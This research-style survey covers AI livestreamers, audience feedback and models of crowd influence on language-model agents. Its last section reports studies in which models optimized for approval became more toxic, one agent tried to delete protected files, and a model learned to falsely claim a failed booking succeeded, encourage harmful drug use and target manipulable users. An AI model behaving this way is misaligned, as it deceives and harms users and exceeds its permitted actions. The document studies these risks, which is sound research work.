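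Viewers address Neuro-sama differently from human streamers, most likely because its show consists largely of answering them. A human streamer can tell a story for ten minutes without input from viewers. If so, the viewers' behavior is partly a result of the format Vedal chose. The study included only one AI streamer, so it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of knowing that the streamer is an AI.

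### Do viewers pay for control?

The researchers conclude that fans pay Neuro-sama for a chance to shape the show. On Neuro-sama's streams, 1.59% of the people who chatted sent a paid message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the human streamers. Neuro-sama's income from these messages also varied less from stream to stream, with a Gini coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the humans. The coefficient is 0 when every stream earns the same amount. The researchers attribute the steadier income to a constant demand for interaction, which is plausible, but they didn't test it, and each figure is based on at most eight streams.

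The fans' own explanations fit this less well. Of those surveyed, 42% had paid for something related to Neuro-sama. Among these payers, 81% gave affection for it as a main reason, and 77% gave support for Vedal. Respondents were asked for their one or two most important reasons. If they kept to that limit, these two answers took up 158 of a possible 200 percentage points, so at most 42% of payers could have chosen influencing the stream. Both findings may be right, because people who pay out of affection still have to write something, and a question is an obvious thing to write to a chatbot.

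In the survey, 68% of payers said they paid mainly at special events such as birthdays, but the researchers deliberately left these events out of the logs. The 85% figure therefore describes ordinary streams and may not hold for the days when fans are most likely to pay.

The largest of these events is an annual "subathon", in which viewers' payments extend the stream under a rule that Vedal set. The payments affect how long the agent runs without the model having to read or obey anything. The Daily Dot reports that the channel gained 126,273 subscriptions in a single record-breaking burst during the subathon that ended in January 2026. These shouldn't all be treated as a reward for Neuro-sama's performance, because Camila, the human streamer from the comparison, had encouraged viewers by promising to show her feet and commission a new avatar.

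### The question that became a birthday segment

The study's example of a proactive message is "What do you remember about me?", the question a viewer paid 500 Bits (Twitch's virtual currency) to ask before Neuro-sama's birthday segment.

The viewer clearly got a response, but may not have caused the whole segment. Neuro-sama was already talking about remembering its viewers and might have started asking them about themselves anyway. The viewer had also asked about one person's past, but the model turned the question into a game for everyone.

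The example also shows why the problem with the definition matters. The question was directly related to what Neuro-sama had just said, so under the instructions in the appendix, it arguably should have counted as reactive or as both.

More importantly, the "proactive" label describes what the viewer was trying to do. The message would still have been proactive if Neuro-sama had ignored the question. The 85% is therefore a rate of attempts, and the study gives no success rate. The researchers could have estimated one from the clips, since each was supposed to include the 30 seconds after the message. That would have meant recording whether Neuro-sama answered, changed the subject or carried on, and comparing paid questions with similar free ones.

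### Viewers who think the chat raised it

Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, studied what viewers say about Neuro-sama afterward. They collected more than 30,000 comments on 331 videos from a YouTube fan channel, posted between January 2023 and April 2025. They dropped comments of ten words or fewer and sampled 1,891 of the roughly 9,000 that remained. One author coded the whole sample, and the two then worked out the themes together.

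Viewers most liked Neuro-sama's distinctive and changing personality, including its relationship with Evil Neuro, a second AI character that Vedal presents as its twin (29% of comments). They also enjoyed its attempts to get around its restrictions and its musings about its own existence (19%), and its father-daughter relationship with Vedal (12%). They worried about the difficulty of moderating it live (14%), emotional harm from an AI that can't take responsibility for it (9%), and bias or toxicity from its training data (7%). One commenter believed a guest was struggling with her mental health and was uncomfortable that Evil Neuro kept urging her to mix chicken with drugs.

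These percentages describe the sample rather than the fans as a whole. To keep popular videos from dominating, the researchers took 20 comments from the video with the most (625) and two from a video with only five, so a comment on the less popular video was about 12 times as likely to be included.

Some commenters blamed the audience for Neuro-sama's rudeness. One wrote that it had been "trained by both chat and Vedal to be mean". Another thought constant positive feedback had encouraged it to be more ruthless, and a third said its sense of right and wrong came from what would amuse Twitch chat. But another believed that Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro were still following the personalities they were given at the start.

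The audience could have made Neuro-sama meaner in several ways. Laughter after an insult could enter the model's context and make another insult more likely for the next few minutes. Vedal could notice which clips spread and adjust the prompt. He could also fine-tune the model on conversations in which viewers liked the insults. Viewers see much the same behavior in each case, so their comments can't show which of these happened, or whether any did.

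Viewers are also unreliable judges of what happens inside the model. Hu and Freeman found that viewers took the AI's eye movements as signs of attention and its blushes as signs of embarrassment, though the researchers regard both as random or badly timed animation. Many viewers described the AI's improvement as growing up, when a software update may have caused it. They could easily mistake the effect of a prompt change for a response to their cheering in the same way.

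Hu and Freeman write that Neuro-sama is "continuously shaped by dynamic input from the entire live stream community". Their data don't support such a strong claim, and they acknowledge that they did not examine how viewers may affect AI streamers. They offer better evidence that viewers influenced the format of the streams. Neuro-sama mostly appeared alone in its early streams, and viewers increasingly encouraged Vedal to join in. He now appears often, though he may have had other reasons for joining.

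### A host, a co-host and a crowd

Because Vedal is present, viewers also affect the model by affecting him. Wang, Berthouze and Singh (2026), in *The Triadic Loop*, propose a framework for streams with a human host, an AI co-host and an audience, in which each continually adapts to the other two. The host shapes the co-host's manner and adjusts to its contributions. The audience interprets the co-host and helps create its identity, while the co-host responds to the audience. Exchanges between the host and audience also influence the co-host.

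The paper's hypothetical example of a failure shows how a mistake could spread. The chat is busy but unhappy, and the co-host mistakes the volume of messages for enthusiasm. The host accepts this reading and becomes more energetic. Viewers feel unheard and leave, and the host concludes that the performance was bad, although the problem began when the co-host misread the chat.

They also argue that a co-host should sometimes go against its host, which they call "strategic misalignment". If the host makes an overconfident prediction about a game, the co-host might mock it because the audience is skeptical too. They add that this needs strict limits because it could turn into harassment.

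The framework is only a proposal. Wang and colleagues present no streams, participants or measurements, though they suggest some measures for later studies. One is the share of a co-host's contributions that are social, such as jokes, rather than practical, such as summaries of the chat:

$$P = \frac{N_{\text{active}}}{N_{\text{active}} + N_{\text{passive}}}$$

On one measure, a co-host that made 90 jokes and gave 10 summaries would score 0.9, even if nobody laughed and the jokes had nothing to do with the chat. Another measure, the correlation over time between the host's emotions and the co-host's, could be high simply because both were reacting to the same exciting game.

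For Neuro-sama, the framework would also need to separate Vedal's two roles. He can tease the model as its host and get a reply within seconds, and he can rewrite its prompt overnight as its operator. If viewers complain that the model has become too mean and it's kinder the next day, Vedal may have responded to the complaint by talking to the model differently or by changing its code, or the complaint may have had no effect.

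### From attempts to effects

Neuro-sama's show is built around answering viewers, but it remains unknown how often viewers succeed when they try to steer the AI, how long the effect lasts and whether months of approval change its persona. To study changes in persona, researchers would need a record of Vedal's changes to the model, prompt and filters. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of an update for the audience's influence.

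Both studies also concern a single, unusually successful streamer and its keenest fans. Other AI streamers may attract different behavior, and it isn't always clear what counts as an AI streamer. In September 2026, the streamer N3on announced that an AI version of himself, which he said ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would stream nonstop. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that when viewers objected, he replied that it wasn't AI.

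## How can attention, crowd suggestions and audience reward be modeled?

The studies of Neuro-sama counted viewers' attempts to steer it. To estimate the effect of those attempts, we need a model of how messages change the agent and how the agent changes its audience. Researchers have models for separate parts of this loop: how one message sets off others, how far to trust a crowd's advice, how people reward a learner, and what happens when a system alters the data used to judge it. Nobody seems to have fitted any of these models to a language-model agent that runs in public.

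### Two coupled updates

Divide a run into steps. At step $t$ the agent acts, and then the audience changes:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$$

$$(N_{t+1},\, k_{t+1},\, m_{t+1}) \sim G(\,\cdot \mid N_t,\, k_t,\, m_t,\, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

- $a_t$ is the agent's action, such as a button press or a post.
- $h_t$ is the part of its history that the agent can still read, meaning its notes and whatever is left in its context.
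- $m_t$ is the audience's messages.
- $N_t$ is the size of the audience, and $k_t$ is its makeup, such as the shares of fans, trolls and token holders.
- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each possible action. It covers the model and the harness together.
- $G$ is the audience's response rule, which gives the probability of each possible audience at the next step.
- The sign $\sim$ means that chance picks the left side, using the probabilities on the right.

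A feedback loop exists only if the messages affect $\pi$ and the actions affect $G$. In Claude Plays Pokémon, $m_t$ probably has no direct effect on the action, because Claude doesn't seem to receive the chat. Viewers could still change $\pi$ itself by persuading Hershey to edit the harness. The second line needs a correction for Truth Terminal, because followers reacted only to the posts that Ayrey let through.

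The feedback an agent gets can change because its audience has changed, even if no viewer changes their mind. Suppose 600 of a streamer's 1,000 viewers prefer the game and 400 prefer insults. After a week of insults, 300 of those who prefer the game leave. Viewers who prefer insults now make up 57% of the audience, up from 40%, so the chat seems to have grown fonder of insults.

In this general form, $G$ could be almost anything, so no amount of data would determine it. Researchers usually model one part of it at a time.

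### Attention: one message sets off others

A Hawkes process is a model of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, apply it to posts that people share and share again. The rate of events at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t) + \sum_{T_i < t} \phi(t - T_i).$$

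For a chat, $\lambda(t)$ is the expected number of messages per minute. The background rate $\lambda_0(t)$ covers messages that no earlier message prompted. $T_i$ is the time of the $i$-th message, and $\phi(x)$ is how much a message raises the rate $x$ minutes later. A common choice is $\phi(x) = \alpha e^{-\delta x}$, where $\alpha$ is the initial jump and $\delta$ sets how fast it fades.

Adding up $\phi$ over all later times gives the branching factor $n$, the average number of messages that one message directly triggers. With the exponential form, $n = \alpha/\delta$. If each message raises the rate by one per minute and the effect fades at a rate of two per minute, $n$ is 0.5.

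One spontaneous message triggers $n$ others on average, these trigger $n^2$, and so on. The total, including the first message, is

$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}.$$

For $n = 0.5$ this is 2 messages, and for $n = 0.9$ it is 10. The total becomes very sensitive to $n$ as $n$ approaches 1, so going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 20. Above 1, each generation is larger than the last and the model predicts endless growth, although a real crowd would run out of people or get bored.

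Outside publicity raises $\lambda_0$, while growth within the audience depends on $n$. A news article that brings in 100 spontaneous messages when $n = 0.5$ leads to 200 messages in total, as do 20 spontaneous messages when $n = 0.9$. We can't tell a well-publicized agent from one with an excitable audience from the total alone, but the timing can help. With the exponential form, a burst fades at the rate $\delta(1-n)$, so for the same $\delta$ it takes five times as long to die down when $n = 0.9$ as when $n = 0.5$.

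Some events also matter far more than others. Rizoiu and colleagues weight each post by its author's influence, because posts by people with many followers get shared more. Marc Andreessen's repost of Truth Terminal would have had a very large weight. The analyst has to decide whether to count it as outside publicity, since Andreessen wasn't one of the account's few followers but was responding to something the model had written.

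### How contagious is a live chat?

The closest match to a streamed agent's audience is the audience of ordinary YouTube broadcasts. *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions* (Luo, Sornette and Lera, 2024) analyzes 92,412 live chat messages from 397 videos. The researchers used a language model to label both the messages and the video subtitles for six emotions, so they could separate reactions to the video from reactions to other viewers. The paper's emotion model has a branching factor for every pair of emotions, such as how much anger a sad message triggers. The overall branching factor, which corresponds to $n$, was 0.80, so one spontaneous emotional expression led to about five in total, including itself.

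Joy was the most contagious emotion. Each joyful message triggered 0.77 more on average, compared with about 0.25 for anger and disgust, but the effects of anger and disgust lasted nearly twice as long. If an agent's harness samples the chat every few minutes, it could therefore still pick up messages influenced by an angry exchange after the effects of a burst of joy have faded.

The figure of 0.80 could be too high because subtitles miss facial expressions, tone of voice and silent on-screen events. If a streamer's character falls into a pit and fifty viewers laugh, the subtitles may not show why, and the model may count the laughter as contagion between viewers. Luo and colleagues warn that treating outside influence as constant creates false contagion. This would be a serious problem for a Pokémon stream, where viewers mostly react to the character walking into obstacles.

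Their sample also leaves out very busy chats. They kept only videos where the median gap between messages was at least one second, while Neuro-sama's viewers sent more than seven messages a second.

More importantly, Luo and colleagues assume that the video affects the chat but the chat doesn't affect the video. They got similar results after removing the videos where this was doubtful. For an AI streamer that answers its viewers, the assumption is plainly wrong, and the error could be large. Suppose each viewer's message triggers 0.5 messages from other viewers. The agent also answers one message in five, and each answer draws two more messages from the audience. A message then leads to

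$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.9$$

further viewer messages, counting both routes. One spontaneous message now produces 10 viewer messages instead of 2. Someone who looked only at the chat would think these viewers were very responsive to each other, when the agent's answers had caused most of the growth.

The solution is to include the agent as a participant. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) gives each of nine people in a group chat a separate message rate and lets the background rate vary over time. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) models contact center conversations, where the customer's first query starts a branch and every later message descends from it. A conversation between an AI streamer and a viewer has much the same structure, except that thousands of other people can interrupt.

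A good-looking fit doesn't prove that the model is right. Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, simulated a Hawkes model that other researchers had proposed for YouTube views. The simulation reproduced the predicted types of rise and fall after a burst of activity, but the speed at which interest faded varied much more among real videos than among simulated ones.

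### Suggestions: how much is a five-vote lead worth?

A Hawkes process can predict when messages will arrive, but not whether an agent should follow them. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes methods that use advice to change the reward, the estimated long-term value of actions, the policy, or only the current decision. A chat message to a language model with fixed weights mostly affects the current decision, unless the agent saves the message.

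In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a way to turn "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability that an action is correct. If each label is accurate with probability $C$, and an action has $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. When $C = 0.6$, a "right" label is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely for a correct action as for an incorrect one. Each "right" label therefore multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 1.5, and each "wrong" label divides them by 1.5. A lead of five "right" labels gives odds of $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ to 1, or a probability of about 0.88. Only the lead matters, so 105 votes to 100 counts as much as 5 to 0.

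The agent can combine the crowd's probabilities with its own by multiplying the two sets and rescaling the results. If the agent's experience gives an action a 10% chance of being right, five extra votes raise this to about 46%. An agent can therefore reasonably decline good advice from a modest majority.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. Across eight combinations of game and feedback quality, the method did about as well as or better than an agent learning alone, while each of three rival methods did worse than the lone agent at least once. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that other researchers later validated the approach with human trainers. But the labels in the original tests came from one teacher at a time. Applying the formula to a Twitch chat would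 require assuming that viewers judge independently of each other, which they usually don't.

The simplest problem is that viewers copy each other. Suppose one viewer types "go left" and four others repeat it without looking at the screen. If each viewer's own judgment is right 60% of the time, the probability that left is correct is 0.60, not the 0.88 that five independent votes would give. In the chats that Luo and colleagues studied, one spontaneous expression of emotion led to about five in total. If advice spreads in the same way, which nobody seems to have measured, a five-vote lead could easily be one viewer's opinion and four copies of it.

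Viewers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, everyone saw a delayed picture, so a large majority could agree on a command that had been right 25 seconds earlier. Adding more viewers with the same delay would only increase the confidence that the formula assigns to the wrong answer.

Coordinated trolls can do more damage. Suppose 200 honest viewers are each right 60% of the time, and they split 120 to 80 in favor of the correct action. If 50 trolls then all vote for the wrong action, it wins by 130 to 120. An agent that still assumed $C = 0.6$ would be 98% sure that the wrong action was correct, even though four-fifths of the voters were honest.

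Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent misjudges its teacher's accuracy. When the labels were right 80% of the time but the agent assumed 55%, it learned little more than it would have without the teacher. Assuming 100% happened to speed up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that too much trust can lead to a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare. The danger is greater with a crowd because it's easy to mistake many messages for strong evidence.

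A separate value of $C$ for every viewer would help. One person who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, which is better evidence than agreement among five independent people who are each right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4 did something roughly similar in the AI Village when it kept a log of which people in the chat to trust. A numerical version would need a record of each person's past advice and how it turned out. Trolls could get around it by changing their names, or by earning trust with good advice and then giving bad advice on an important decision.

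The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what "right" means. When Paleink said that a store name was too long, the advice related to the agent's goal. The viewer who asked o1 to play Wordle wanted something else, and may have judged well what would be fun to watch. $C$ therefore can't be used to decide whether the agent should be fundraising or playing Wordle.

### Reward: people grade improvement

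The simplest model of audience reward gives each kind of action a fixed score. For example, a joke might always earn 30 likes and a progress report 10, regardless of what the agent did before. People training a learner don't seem to give rewards this way.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without stepping on certain squares. The workers rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same safe but slow route. Whether workers rewarded or punished the first step of this route depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. On average, they rated it 9.8 if they had seen a bad dog, −18.3 if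 they had seen an alright dog and −10.8 if they had seen a good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its current policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start. An action worth 5 has an advantage of +3 if the agent's usual behavior is worth 2, and −3 if it is worth 8. As a good action becomes routine, its advantage shrinks to zero and the agent stops receiving praise for it.

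Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of this advantage, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw images in *Minecraft*. People can give this feedback without calculating anything, but they have to watch the learner long enough to know what it usually does. Someone who has just opened a stream can't know that, so they might wonder why Claude took 78 hours to leave Mt. Moon when a regular viewer would cheer.

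Audiences and trainers also want different things. The workers were trying to teach the dog a route, while viewers may reward whatever is surprising, including failure. Viewers' feedback would still depend on the agent's past behavior, but following it wouldn't necessarily improve the agent's work.

### A public agent that learned from a crowd

The best precedent for a public agent trained by its audience is Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO that long predates language-model agents (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*). Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with special commands, and it treated a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. It used this feedback to adjust how often it took each action.

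Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 instances of feedback from 254 users. It learned the preferences of the users who expressed clear ones, even though its average reward fell over time, which would normally mean that the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues attribute the decline to users getting bored with actions they had once liked and to satisfied users no longer bothering to reward it. A streamed agent's likes could likewise fall because it is getting worse, because viewers are bored with what it does, or because satisfied viewers have stopped giving them.

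A few people also supplied much of the feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, called User M, gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. User M loved "roll calls", a word game in which people declare their agreement with a statement, and Cobot learned to choose them 99% of the time for this user. If Cobot had learned one policy from everyone's feedback, User M's might have led it to choose roll calls for the whole room. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few users to dominate, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was present.

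This worked in a room that usually held between five and twenty people. A stream with thousands of viewers would get far less feedback from each of them, and even in that room most users gave Cobot too little feedback for it to detect any strong preference.

### How provocation can take over

Suppose an account writes two kinds of post. Provocative posts get 30 responses each and on-goal posts get 10. At first, 10% of the posts are provocative. After each batch, the operator sets the next batch's shares in proportion to the responses that each kind received in total. If $p_t$ is the provocative share in batch $t$, then

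$$p_{t+1} = \frac{30\,p_t}{30\,p_t + 10\,(1-p_t)}.$$

Out of 100 posts, the 10 provocative ones receive 300 responses and the 90 on-goal ones receive 900. Provocative posts therefore get $300/1{,}200$ of the responses, so the next batch is 25% provocative. The share rises to 50%, 75% and 90% in the three batches after that. The odds of a post being provocative triple with each batch because provocative posts get three times as many responses per post.

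If the operator uses popularity as a guide, this happens even if neither the operator nor the model is trying to provoke anyone. The same arithmetic would apply if the harness showed the agent its response counts and the agent adjusted in proportion, or if somebody trained the model on its most popular posts. No published evidence establishes that Truth Terminal's model received such counts or that Ayrey chose its posts by popularity.

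The number of responses per post probably wouldn't stay fixed. If viewers grade an agent against its usual behavior, as the dog's trainers did, provocation should lose some of its appeal once it becomes routine. Suppose a provocative post would get 30 responses if such posts were extremely rare, and 4 fewer for every 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the agent's posts. An on-goal post still gets 10 responses.

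| Batch | Provocative share if responses are fixed | Responses per post | Provocative share if novelty wears off | Responses per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12 | 10% | 11.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 22% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 20 | 38% | 11.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 47% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 28 | 50% | 10.0 |

If the response to each kind of post is fixed, the account becomes more popular as it abandons its goal. If the novelty of provocative posts wears off, the drift stops when half the posts are provocative and both kinds get 10 responses. The account then gets no more response than if all its posts had stayed on goal.

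### A stable audience strategy may not be the best one

Past popularity can be a bad guide to future popularity because changing the mix of posts changes how the audience responds. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in predictive systems. In one of its examples, a bank decides an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's later data seem to confirm its prediction.

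Write $\theta$ for the system's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears when people use a system with those settings, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss, or size of the error, on a piece of data $Z$. Perdomo and colleagues define two different solutions:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

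$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\arg\min$ means the setting that makes that average smallest. A stable setting is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change the setting. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that its optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". An optimal setting has the lowest loss once we account for how each possible setting would change the data.

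In the second posting example, the even split is stable because both kinds of post get 10 responses, so there is no apparent reason to change it. But the account would get the most responses, an average of 12.5 per post, if it kept provocative posts at 25%. That mix isn't stable, because a provocative post gets 20 responses and an on-goal post gets 10. An operator who posts more of whatever gets more responses will add provocation and end up with fewer responses overall.

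Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to make the same distinction. In one version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps correcting the forecast to match the results will move to 70%, 74%, 74.8% and eventually 75%, where the forecast is exactly right and therefore stable. A forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccurate odds raise it.

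Retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth, has a single minimum with sufficiently steep sides (strongly convex), and the data don't react too strongly to small changes in the settings. Without these conditions, it may never settle. In the posting example, an operator who could tell what each kind of post would have earned, and who always switched entirely to the more rewarding kind, would alternate between all provocation and none.

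Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal points lie close together under certain conditions. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that the points can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and must anticipate the other's response. To get the most responses, an operator would have to predict how the audience would change instead of reacting to last month's numbers.

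The theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same data, which is doubtful when the audience remembers earlier events, as people who had watched the AI Village's first fundraiser might. The settings are also optimal only for the loss that the operator has chosen. If the account were meant to raise money for charity, the mix that gets the most responses might raise less than a mix with no provocation.

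### What would it take to fit these models?

| Model | Data it needs | Closest existing fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkes process | The time and sender of every message, the agent's actions, and outside publicity | YouTube live chats (Luo and colleagues) |
| Policy shaping | Each viewer's suggestions, what other viewers had already suggested, and which action was right | Simulated teachers (Griffith and colleagues) and later human trainers |
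| Behavior-dependent reward | Responses to each action, what the agent had been doing before, and who responded | The virtual dog (MacGlashan and colleagues); Cobot learned from a real crowd with a different method |
| Performative prediction | Audience responses to several versions of the agent, ideally including a return to an earlier version | A partly simulated test based on real data (Perdomo and colleagues) |

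A Hawkes model of the AI Village is probably the easiest to try, because the public dataset includes message times. The dataset also records the agents' actions, which would help to distinguish viewers reacting to each other from viewers reacting to the same mistake by an agent. Rizoiu and colleagues warn that messages sent before the data begin can still influence later ones, so a record that starts in the middle of a busy conversation will distort a small sample.

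Pokémon is better suited to testing advice because it's often clear which move is right. Someone could label a sample of suggestions from a stream's chat and estimate $C$ separately for routes, battles and puzzles. The agent wouldn't need to have read the chat, so existing streams could be used if their messages and video survive. This would measure the quality of the advice but not what Claude would have done with it.

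Reward and performative prediction are harder to study from old records because both require knowing which response counts reached the agent or its operator, and when the operator changed the prompt. Researchers could collect the missing records by running several versions of an agent in front of language-model viewers, but the fitted response rule would then describe those viewers rather than human audiences.

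*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) studies how conversations persist on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents are each other's audience. Models of how those agents reply to each other might also apply to streamed agents, but they would need to account for human viewers losing interest, going to sleep and spending their own money.

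## What happens to a language model that is optimized for audience approval?

When developers optimize a language model for audience approval, it usually gets more approval and becomes more agreeable or cheerful. In several simulations, models also learned to lie, invent figures or encourage self-destructive habits, though some of the most striking increases in such behavior were small in absolute terms. There is less evidence from real audiences. When Meta trained a chatbot on its users' heart reactions, it got more hearts but also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model flattered people and urged them to act on impulse.

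### Revising, selecting and retraining

Approval can change a model's output through in-context revision, selection or retraining. In in-context revision, the harness gives the model audience feedback on its earlier outputs, and the model adjusts the next one. Its weights stay the same, so the adjustment can end when the feedback leaves the context. In selection, a person or program collects several outputs and publishes the one the audience likes best. The model may never receive the result. In retraining, a developer updates the weights to make well-received outputs more likely. This affects every later conversation, including those with people who gave no feedback.

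All three can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while failing at what the measure is meant to track. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking after training, when the weights are fixed but the model can still adapt to feedback in its context.

Selection and retraining can have very different long-term effects. Suppose 1% of a model's drafts contain an invented statistic, and the audience always prefers those drafts. An operator who publishes the favorite of four drafts will publish an invented statistic

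$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

of the time, and that rate won't change however long the operator continues. But if a developer retrains the model until its drafts resemble the published posts, the next round starts at 3.9% and ends at about 15%, and the round after that reaches 47%. Many training methods work roughly like this, by selecting the best of several outputs and then training on the winners.

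### Rewriting tweets for engagement

In 2024, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a Twitter agent and optimize its tweets for engagement. According to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the tweets also became more toxic, although nobody had asked for that. Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. It can also happen without an audience, as when another of their agents tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task.

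Wan and colleagues define it formally. After $t$ steps, an agent has engaged in in-context reward hacking if

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1).$$

Here $u$ is the instruction and $\tau_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$. $R_h$ and $R_s$ are human ratings of how helpful and how safe its behavior has been. The agent has become better at its task but less safe.

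A rerun of the tweet task on four models tested whether later versions of a tweet were generally more toxic than earlier ones. The table gives the share of runs in which toxicity rose.

| Model | No safeguard | Prompt that puts safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

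If the rewriting had no effect, we would still expect toxicity to rise in about half the runs by chance. GPT-3.5's result is therefore only slightly above chance, although its average upward trend was statistically significant. The other three models show a clearer effect. These percentages don't measure how toxic the tweets became, because a run counts the same whether the last tweet was abusive or only slightly ruder than the first.

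LCO, the safeguard that Wan and colleagues propose, has the model write a few safety rules before it starts. The model then produces several drafts, combines the good ones and rewrites the bad ones, and GPT-4o helps choose the final version. In Wan and colleagues' results, the simpler safety prompt reduced the problem more than LCO did on GPT-3.5 and Qwen, although they claim that LCO did better than every alternative.

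GPT-3.5, rather than people, scored how engaging the tweets were, so the agents may have been learning what a language model expects people to like. All four models are also much older than the ones streaming in 2026.

Two studies examined how AI agents respond to feedback from a live community on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared each agent's new posts with its earlier popular and unpopular ones. If agents were learning from upvotes, the new posts should have been more like the popular ones. On average they were equally similar to both, and the results largely overlapped with those from randomly shuffled data. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and then drifted away from their stated personas.

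These findings are compatible because an agent can post more without changing what it writes about, and can drift from its persona without moving toward what earned upvotes. The null result suggests that a visible score isn't enough to make an agent try to raise it. In the tweet experiment, the agent's whole task was to increase engagement. Many Moltbook agents probably had no such instruction, and some may never have checked their scores.

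### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports much more serious behavior after retraining. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave especially good responses a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. Training then made the liked responses more likely and the disliked ones less likely.

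| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

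Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. But in these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for the therapy setting, because many people would value an honest answer. So they made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. When only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

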